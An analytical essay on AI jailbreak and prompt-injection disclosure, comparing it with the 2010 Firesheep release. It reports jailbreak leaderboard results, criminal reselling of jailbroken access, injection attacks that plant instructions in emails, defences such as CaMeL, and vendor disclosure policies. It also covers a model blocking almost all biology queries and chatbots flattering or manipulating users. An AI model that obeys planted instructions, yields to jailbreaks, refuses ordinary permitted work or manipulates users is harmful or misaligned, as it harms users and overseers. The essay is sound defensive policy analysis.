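The case for withholding a jailbreak is stronger than it was for withholding Firesheep. The additional attackers Firesheep enabled seem to have been mostly pranksters. A universal jailbreak of a highly capable model could help someone do far more damage, and its finder couldn't know in advance how people would use it.

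But when a jailbreak is withheld, outsiders can't check it. Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim about Fable 5 even though examples were available, so a claim without any should count for less. The vendor also can't train a classifier on an attack it has never seen. A finder who tells the vendor privately has made an ordinary private report, which the vendor may not act on. If the finder tells nobody, the weakness remains until someone else discovers it.

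Keeping a jailbreak secret protects the public only until someone else finds one, which may not take long. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported in the week of 11 July that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, as the model went on general release. The institute has expert staff, so this doesn't mean that a criminal could have found them as quickly.

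The newsletter called this the same pattern that had forced Fable 5 offline, but the two findings differed in severity. Amazon's jailbreak was narrow, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5. The institute's jailbreaks were universal, which is more serious, yet the US government lifted its restrictions on access to GPT-5.6 Sol and the model went public the same week. A jailbreak's severity alone is therefore a poor predictor of how a government will respond.

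### Criminal use

If public jailbreaks do harm, some of it should show up in the criminal market for services built on language models. In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Cui and colleagues studied 212 malicious services advertised in underground marketplaces. They identified eight underlying models and 182 prompts that the services used to get round the safeguards of commercial models. Other services ran open-weight models that had no safeguards, so they needed no jailbreak. Trend Micro's *Back to the Hype* (2024) describes sellers of "jailbreak-as-a-service", whose customers pay for a chat window connected to a commercial model with the jailbreak already applied.

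Like Firesheep, these sellers made an existing kind of attack easier to use. Free jailbreaks were all over Reddit, just as Hamster had been free for three years before Firesheep, but people still paid for something easier. That suggests that publishing a raw jailbreak helps fewer criminals than publishing a finished product would, although sellers may package the raw jailbreak.

The best-documented case involves a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Masada, 2025) reports that its members collected customers' login credentials exposed online, used them to get into AI services including Microsoft's, altered what the services would do, and resold the access. Buyers used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued, and a court let it seize a website central to the operation.

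The group's software for producing images with stolen credentials had been publicly available on GitHub, TechCrunch reported when Microsoft filed the suit. But the people accused of the abuse had written it themselves, so it would have made no difference if researchers had withheld their own tools. The stolen credentials were probably at least as important as the jailbreak, because they gave buyers access that someone else paid for and that Microsoft could not easily trace to the buyers.

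None of this establishes how much public jailbreaks contribute to crime. Matching the prompts that criminals sell against public collections, like the one Shen and colleagues assembled, would show how many the sellers had copied. Even a high number would not prove that publication had enabled the crimes, since a seller who couldn't copy a jailbreak might have written one or switched to an open-weight model.

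That last option limits the harm a public jailbreak can do when the model is no better than the ones criminals can download, but it gives no protection when the model is far better, as Mythos 5 was in June 2026. A universal jailbreak of such a model would be worth a lot to a reseller, at least until free models caught up, which Moussouris expected to take only months.

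## Tests of fixes: can jailbreaks and prompt injection be closed?

The websites that Firesheep targeted could adopt HTTPS, which stopped the attack completely and cost little to run. AI vendors have no fix as good. Some lack jailbreak defences that their competitors already use, and public pressure could plausibly get them to add those defences. But skilled attackers can still jailbreak even the best-defended models, and the most dependable protection against prompt injection so far is to remove some of the product's abilities.

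### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried the same jailbreaks on the flagship models of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums, and wrote software to combine them. It then tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had put together. The harmful requests covered five kinds of attack: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and computer.

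Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each one on eight requests per area. Only those that worked on at least half were tested on a further 24, and then on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area. It then estimated what an attacker would spend to find one by random search.

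| Model (vendor) | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and none were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts are probably a bit low, because FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample and flagged only 2.3% of the failures as successes. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so the counts don't measure how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

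The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are useful for ranking the models but are not a market price. The $14,000 figure is only a lower bound, which depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If one random combination in 500 worked on Claude Fable 5, a test of 1,000 combinations would still have about a one-in-seven chance of finding none that worked.

### Vendors that lag behind their peers

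*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, argues that every weakness it found already has a known defence, and that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". That is hard to dispute for these particular attacks, because two other companies' models withstood them. The post also says that anyone could find the components of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching. This is the closest parallel in AI to Facebook's position in October 2010, when the attack was already well known and Gmail already used HTTPS for everyone.

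FAR.AI used the comparison to propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably get help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. To meet the standard, FAR.AI recommends several layers of defence: filters on requests and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal signals, and training that makes the model put its developer's rules above a user's instructions. A model that meets the standard isn't necessarily secure, but if it fails, attackers can break it with methods that competing developers have already dealt with.

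Catching up would still take much longer than GitHub's ten days. Timm and colleagues say the strongest safeguards they tested seem to have taken more than a year of work, beginning with systems that Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. A company starting now could go faster by copying published methods, but it can't just wait for its models to get smarter. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK's AI Security Institute reported only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. The time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, and Davies attributed the gains to engineering effort.

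Vendors have focused their effort on the misuse that worried them most. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. xAI's record looks similar. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, so xAI could evidently close a gap, at least against this set of attacks. But the newer model did no better in the other four areas.

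It is unclear whether publishing jailbreaks would make vendors like xAI and Google catch up. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they used because they expected vendors to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared ones. The underlying techniques still worked on two of the four models. If they are right about the vendors, publication often leads a vendor to block the circulating text without fixing the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, are more positive and say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Even if that is true of each jailbreak, the next variant may still get through.

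FAR.AI publicized its findings without releasing a tool. It gave the companies a full report in advance and left operational details out of the public version. Grok has since improved on at least one measure, a ranking published by the security company F5. Grok 4.5 entered that ranking at the bottom in August (F5, 2026), and Grok 4.7 is third in a later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. The timing would fit a response to bad press, but xAI may have planned the work anyway. F5's ranking also seems to measure something rather different from FAR.AI's, since it puts Claude Fable 5.1 seventh.

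Google still trails OpenAI in resisting jailbreaks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, the chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, it was 1.4% and 2.9%.

A slow vendor matters more with jailbreaks than a slow website did with Firesheep in 2010. Once GitHub had fixed its site, GitHub's users were safe there whatever Facebook did. But someone whom Claude refuses can ask Grok instead, so one vendor's fix only partly protects potential victims until the others follow.

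### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI left out attacks in which the attacker studies the model's response to each attempt and adjusts the next one. That was reasonable for a minimum standard, but a determined attacker would adapt this way. At about the time FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI Security Institute found several for hacking tasks within hours. The two results are compatible, because experts who work on a specific model can jailbreak it even if it resists every well-known attack.

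Other evidence supports this. An October 2025 paper found that most published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection failed once attackers adapted to them. Davies's team had jailbroken every system it tested. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office's covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok became public. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that all four chatbots refused at first, then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. The office ran only four tests, which give little indication of how often this happens.

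The largest recent trial is a public contest that Gray Swan held over 12 days that November. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Among the ranked models, the rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant to 11.4% for the least.

Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, broke anything, though all of them had come to try. Current safeguards therefore seem to work largely because breaking them takes skill and patience. They can keep out most novices, which is worth a lot, but a published universal jailbreak undoes that protection until the vendor blocks it. HTTPS, by contrast, protected people even from someone nearby running Firesheep.

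Still, defenders have gained ground. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on such attacks for a decade, was fairly pessimistic about stopping misuse until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the leaderboard. If the time needed to break a model keeps rising from minutes to hours to weeks, even an incomplete fix can deter most people.

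### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is more pessimistic about prompt injection. In the centre's December 2025 article, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the site's database runs them. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which mark the parts of a request that are data so the database never treats them as commands.

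Language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection, because they take in instructions and data as one run of text and only predict what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour their instructions or by labelling untrusted text. But David C argues that these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none, so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. He calls the models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds. Where the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong technology to use.

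This argument is about how current models work, and someone may yet invent one that keeps instructions and data apart. But vendors are not promising that. In a December post, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported, and compared it to scams. OpenAI also keeps searching for new attacks, which it would not need to do if it had a permanent fix. The post describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find attacks on its browser agent, so that it can patch them before criminals use them.

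Models have become quite good at resisting planted instructions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 figure for attacks hidden in outside content. If that means the model resisted 97.13% of attempts, about one in 35 got through. An attacker who made 24 independent attempts would then have an even chance of at least one success, and one who made 100 would have about a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's test attacks may be better than most criminals' attacks, so the true odds could be much lower. But an attacker can cheaply plant text on a hundred web pages, and needs only one success against an agent with access to someone's bank account.

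### Designs that limit what an agent can do

The nearest thing to HTTPS for prompt injection is a design called CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It assumes that planted text will sometimes fool a model, and is meant to limit what a fooled model can do. It uses two models, which *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes as a planner that never sees what the agent's tools return, and a quarantined model that handles unsafe content but makes no decisions.

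Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a supplier's address in last week's emails and send an invoice to it. The planner receives only that request and writes a short program to search the emails, extract the address and send the invoice. The quarantined model then reads the emails and returns an address. If an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one.

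The email could still supply a false address, so CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a set of rules. A rule might require the assistant to ask the user before sending an invoice to an address that came from a stranger's email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up on using the design in companies, describes these rules as a layer around the model that works even when nobody can see or change the model's insides.

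CaMeL offers narrower protection than HTTPS, but of a similar kind. Ordinary program code enforces the plan and the rules, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the instruction to forward the bank statements. But CaMeL can't ensure that the answers are true. If a recruiter's assistant reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to give a high score, it may still give one, since that involves no forbidden action. The protection is also only as good as the rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that the programs are written in a restricted form of Python, whose features make it hard to prove strong guarantees about where information can flow.

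The design also makes the system somewhat less useful, because the planner has to decide the steps before the system reads anything. That works for the invoice, but a coding agent often has to read an error message before it can choose its next step. Rules that require the user's permission have a drawback too, since people who see many such requests tend to approve them without looking.

David C also recommends a simpler rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something from an outsider, its privileges should drop to the outsider's. Under this rule, Cline's bug-sorting agent, which read reports from strangers, could not have reached the company's release credentials.

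OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, a cruder limit already available to the public, cuts off the routes by which a prompt injection could make the assistant send data out. It limits web browsing, for instance, to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Willison (2026) noted in June that OpenAI was offering the mode even to free accounts, and thought it looked "really good". OpenAI says planted text can still reach the assistant and distort its answers.

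Lockdown Mode disables live browsing, agent mode, deep research and file downloads, among other features, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. It is optional, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. A far smaller share of users will probably turn it on than turned on Facebook's optional HTTPS setting. OpenAI can hardly make it the default, because it removes many of the features that people use an agent for.

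### The cost in refused requests

A vendor could stop every jailbreak by refusing every request, so a fair test of safeguards must also count the harmless requests they block. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. FAR.AI ranks models only by how hard they are to break, which favours the most cautious ones.

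According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. FAR.AI ran its tests in July, before Anthropic relaxed these blocks, so the clean result in biology comes from a version of the model that was nearly useless to biologists.

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules of the classifier behind these blocks and retrained it, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in its own tests. In effect, the company decided that most of its earlier blocks were unnecessary. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly get through, though *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still blocked,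 and Anthropic acknowledges that professional researchers still can't use the model for drug development.

Anthropic added the blocks because its assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that was available nowhere else, and because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. It is often impossible to tell from a request whether its purpose is good or bad, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. One solution is to check the person instead, and Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards on some of its models.

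HTTPS slowed some pages and broke some applications for a while, but no site had to stop serving a whole profession to adopt it. Pressuring websites was therefore fairly safe, because companies that gave in ended up with a better product. Pressure over jailbreaks can make a vendor's product less useful. For example, the classifier that Anthropic added after the June shutdown blocked harmless coding requests more often.

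### Open-weight models

All these fixes depend on the vendor controlling the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release. The developer can publish a safer version later, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

Safeguard classifiers don't secure open-weight models, because they are separate programs that whoever runs the model can leave out. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in its parameters, but someone who has the parameters can train it further until it stops refusing. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can add its own filters, but these affect only people who use that host. Artificial Analysis therefore tests open-weight models without classifiers, as a motivated attacker would run them.

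Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models also did worst in Gray Swan's tests of how models behave as autonomous agents.

As with GPT-OSS, publishing a jailbreak for one of these models can at most improve the next release, and it may not do even that. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI study, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor.

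## Disclosure policies for AI flaws

Butler could defend Firesheep as a last resort, because Perry and others had been warning the websites for years. Someone who finds a jailbreak today can make the same defence only if private reporting fails, and many AI companies barely have a process for it. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of the most dangerous jailbreaks, but mostly from people who agree to keep them secret.

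### What vendors' policies cover

Piao and colleagues conducted the main survey of these policies. They selected 264 companies from lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each company's reporting policy on its website, on platforms that host bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) and through web searches. About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy for accepting reports without paying, and 21 companies offered little more than an email address. The remaining 96 had no reporting channel.

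That total overstates the problem for jailbreaks. Only 8% of companies that supply AI models lacked a channel. The worst group was data science platforms, at 68%, which outsiders may find harder to reach and attack.

But a vendor that accepts reports of security flaws may not want to hear about jailbreaks. Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and few of those mentioned jailbreaks.

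| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the vendor's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |

The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that vendors care most about flaws that hurt them or their customers. One reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". LinkedIn had given Perry a similar excuse for not fixing session hijacking.

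Google's other reason was that fully fixing jailbreaks might be infeasible. That is a fair point, but it can't be the whole explanation, because prompt injection has no complete fix either, and most of the policies that mention it accept reports of it.

The survey also covered safe harbour, a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included some form of it, compared with 18% of the others. The two-thirds figure probably overstates how well the promise protects people who look for jailbreaks, because they have to ask a model for forbidden material, which breaks the vendor's usage policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that safe harbour may not clearly apply to them when the vendor has excluded jailbreaks from its security programme.

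Vendors have been rewriting these policies quickly. At least 20 companies changed what they said about AI flaws in 2024, and more than 15 did so in 2025 by August, when the survey's data ended. The largest vendors have changed their programmes again since then.

### What the largest vendors offer

Rich Barton-Cooper of the research training programme MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI reviewed the main options for disclosing AI flaws in August 2026. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper has had a report ignored and FAR.AI tests models for many of the vendors. But they quote the programmes' terms, which are clear enough.

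| Vendor | Jailbreaks covered | How to report | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty, for accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement covering all findings |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty, for accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Hacking, on Claude Fable 5 | Open programme on the HackerOne platform | Unpaid; no secrecy agreement; finder agrees the publication date with Anthropic |
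| Google | No dedicated programme | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Excluded from its bug bounty | Email address | None stated |

Meta also excludes jailbreaks. Google has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers to rely on the reporting buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, the "thumbs-down" button produced no acknowledgement, and neither route let them report a method rather than a single answer. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

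SpaceXAI's response was worse. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automatic reply. This is only one report, and someone there may have read it and acted without replying. But nine months later Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's tests, so the company had not solved the problem.

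Developers may stay silent because they fear being sued. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Nobody has shown that this is why SpaceXAI didn't answer, and having too few staff to handle its messages would explain it just as well.

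Anthropic's programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks is the best of these. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, and the finder can also tell other vendors whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic opened the programme after the US government's order took Fable 5 off the market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is so much more open than the company's programme for weapons jailbreaks because of that pressure, not the size of the risk.

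They are probably right about what prompted it. There is also a decent reason for more secrecy about weapons, since instructions for making one stay dangerous after the vendor has fixed the model. But that reason only justifies hiding the model's answers, not stopping a finder from ever saying that the jailbreak existed.

The programme for hacking jailbreaks is also flawed because it doesn't pay. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

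### What secrecy costs

Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" elsewhere without the company's express consent. OpenAI's terms are just as broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." An NDA (non-disclosure agreement) is a contract to keep information secret.

These terms take away the finder's main way to pressure the vendor, the threat to publish on a set date, so the vendor can fix the jailbreak whenever it likes. The vendor may still move fast, since it invited the reports and is paying for them. Outsiders can't tell whether it does, because the same agreements keep repair times secret.

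The agreements may also stop a participant who finds a jailbreak from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it isn't clear that such warnings are allowed.

Some capable people would rather not take part in bounties that require secrecy. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, sees no reason to accept secrecy "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", and points out that the finder might not be paid. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, a Hacker News user wrote that the work was very much in their area, but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Others complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission. These few forum comments suggest that the terms put off some of the people OpenAI wanted, but don't show how many.

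Gleave personally knows people at many of the vendors. He reports that they listen, but still dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable and never guarantee a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want narrower agreements that would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let the finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. In the meantime, the finder could tell governments and other affected vendors.

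### One report for several vendors

Piao and colleagues note that researchers had for some time been calling for standard reports and legal protection. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system meant to standardise reports. To design it, they compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

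The 12 systems had little in common. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight passed information to other organisations. Longpre and colleagues found that many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and think this confusion is part of the reason people post so many jailbreaks on social media.

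With FLARE-AI, a finder answers a few questions about the kind of flaw and then sees only the fields that apply, six of which are required. The system produces a standard report, which the finder can download or send to several vendors, coordinators and incident databases at once. It can also send reports to CERT/CC.

The form also has to account for laws against possessing sexual images of children. Possession is a crime whatever the reason, so someone who saves evidence that a model produces such images may be breaking the law. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on this.

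FLARE-AI should help when a report would otherwise go to the wrong place. It might have saved Rehberger several days with Amazon Q, for example. It would help less when a vendor receives a report and ignores it, as Cline did.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent clearinghouse to grade each jailbreak, report it to every affected vendor and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline for fixing it. The vendors would fund a reward for the finder. The clearinghouse would also publish the number of jailbreaks found in each model and how long they took to fix. Those figures would be valuable even if the rest of the plan failed, because jailbreaks currently have no equivalent of Project Zero's record of software fixes.

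### Transluce's 60-day limit

Organisations that test AI models have begun to set their own disclosure rules. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has one of the more detailed policies. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, treats security vulnerabilities differently from what Transluce calls behavioural flaws.

A flaw counts as a security vulnerability if nearly everyone agrees that it is undesirable, malicious people could soon use it to cause concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Transluce will generally tell the vendor about such a flaw before the public and publish within 60 days. It may agree to a longer delay if the vendor is making a good-faith effort. The 60-day limit is shorter than Project Zero's current 90 days and matches the one Project Zero will adopt in February 2027.

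For behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation and harm to users' mental health, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the vendor first. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the vendor is likely to make the fix in time, and whether keeping quiet would help the public. If a chatbot manipulates its users, for instance, publishing this could help people choose a safer product and would be of little use to criminals.

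Session hijacking in 2010 would have met all three conditions for a security vulnerability. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but it is doubtful that they meet the condition that a fix be feasible. A vendor can usually train a safeguard classifier to block a particular jailbreak, as Anthropic did in June, without stopping the next one. Under a strict reading, many jailbreaks would fail this condition, and Transluce would then have to judge them individually.

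The 60-day rule has exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would do more harm than good, such as ones that would help someone make a biological weapon, "especially for open weight models" and other systems that nobody can patch. Publicity can't push a vendor into fixing a flaw it is unable to fix, though a strict believer in the Firesheep precedent might still expect publication.

Under another exception, Transluce may give no advance notice to a vendor that offers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This threat gives vendors a reason to adopt decent policies before anyone finds a flaw. But if Transluce carried it out, the vendor's users and the public would lose the protection of an early fix because of how the vendor treats researchers. Transluce can still limit the damage by holding back dangerous details.

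Transluce acknowledges that when it tests a model under a non-disclosure agreement, the agreement may override the 60 days. In those cases, it promises only to try to follow the spirit of its rules.

### Scoring how easy a jailbreak is to use

Finders and vendors often disagree about how serious a jailbreak is, as Anthropic and the White House did over Fable 5. Software security has a standard severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades them by the capabilities attackers gain, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.

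The Forum's criteria closely match a draft from that summer and very likely grew out of it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to Anthropic's 30 June announcement that Fable 5 was coming back. Mitchell (2026) reported the draft on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

In the draft, Anthropic rates hacking jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. The rating combines scores on four questions:

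| Axis | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Output that matches or speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different hacking tasks does it work on? | More tasks and targets |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill turns the technique into a working attack? | Less effort and less skill with AI models |
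| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | The technique is already public or very easy to find |

The total sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level, for example when no fix is expected from the vendor, but they can't lower it.

Ease of use, the quality that Firesheep changed, has its own axis. But a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month would have given attackers something new, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

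Under the same rule, Firesheep could easily have scored zero for capability gain and received the lowest rating, because it gave experts almost nothing new. Yet it was simple enough for people who had never hijacked a session to use. The comparison is rough because the draft is meant for grading jailbreaks, not the programs people build around them, and reviewers could have raised the rating. Still, a scale based on what experts gain is likely to underrate a tool that mainly lets novices carry out attacks.

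The rule also suits Anthropic, which had just argued that Amazon's jailbreak was trivial because other models could do the same things. That is a good reason to have someone other than the vendor do the scoring, though it doesn't make the rule wrong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft but also want vendors to publish their grading rules and let finders appeal to an independent expert.

A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted finder keeps confidential can score zero. This is a sensible measure of current risk, but if vendors use the ratings to decide what to fix first, it gives finders an incentive to publish, because a jailbreak posted online will get higher priority than one reported confidentially. Vendors could avoid this by scoring confidential reports as if the technique were about to leak.

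### Publishing when a vendor doesn't answer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that some finders publish anyway "to gain attention, in retaliation, or to force a rapid fix". Butler's argument is the last of these, and Perry's complaint that "nobody listened" without a tool would also apply to reports sent to SpaceXAI. Transluce makes a milder version of the case. It wants to keep its freedom to publish partly to "advance developers' accountability and incentives to remediate issues".

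Barton-Cooper and Gleave nonetheless oppose posting a powerful jailbreak on social media, because "bad actors could use it to harvest dangerous information" before the vendor has patched the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a set of standard tests for jailbreaks, distinguishes information that merely documents a weakness from information that "materially reduces the effort, expertise, or resources required to exploit it". It recommends publishing total scores, broad types of attack and cleaned-up examples, and taking particular care with open-weight models.

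Firesheep would fail that test badly, since its purpose was to reduce the effort. Butler could call its release a last resort, but a finder ignored by an AI vendor usually has other steps left, including telling a government, warning other vendors and publishing test results without the method.

Barton-Cooper went public without releasing the jailbreak. About ten months after SpaceXAI's automatic reply, the article with Gleave named the company and described what the model had produced. It showed readers that SpaceXAI had apparently ignored a report about chemical weapons, but it left out the jailbreak method and so gave would-be attackers almost nothing they could use.
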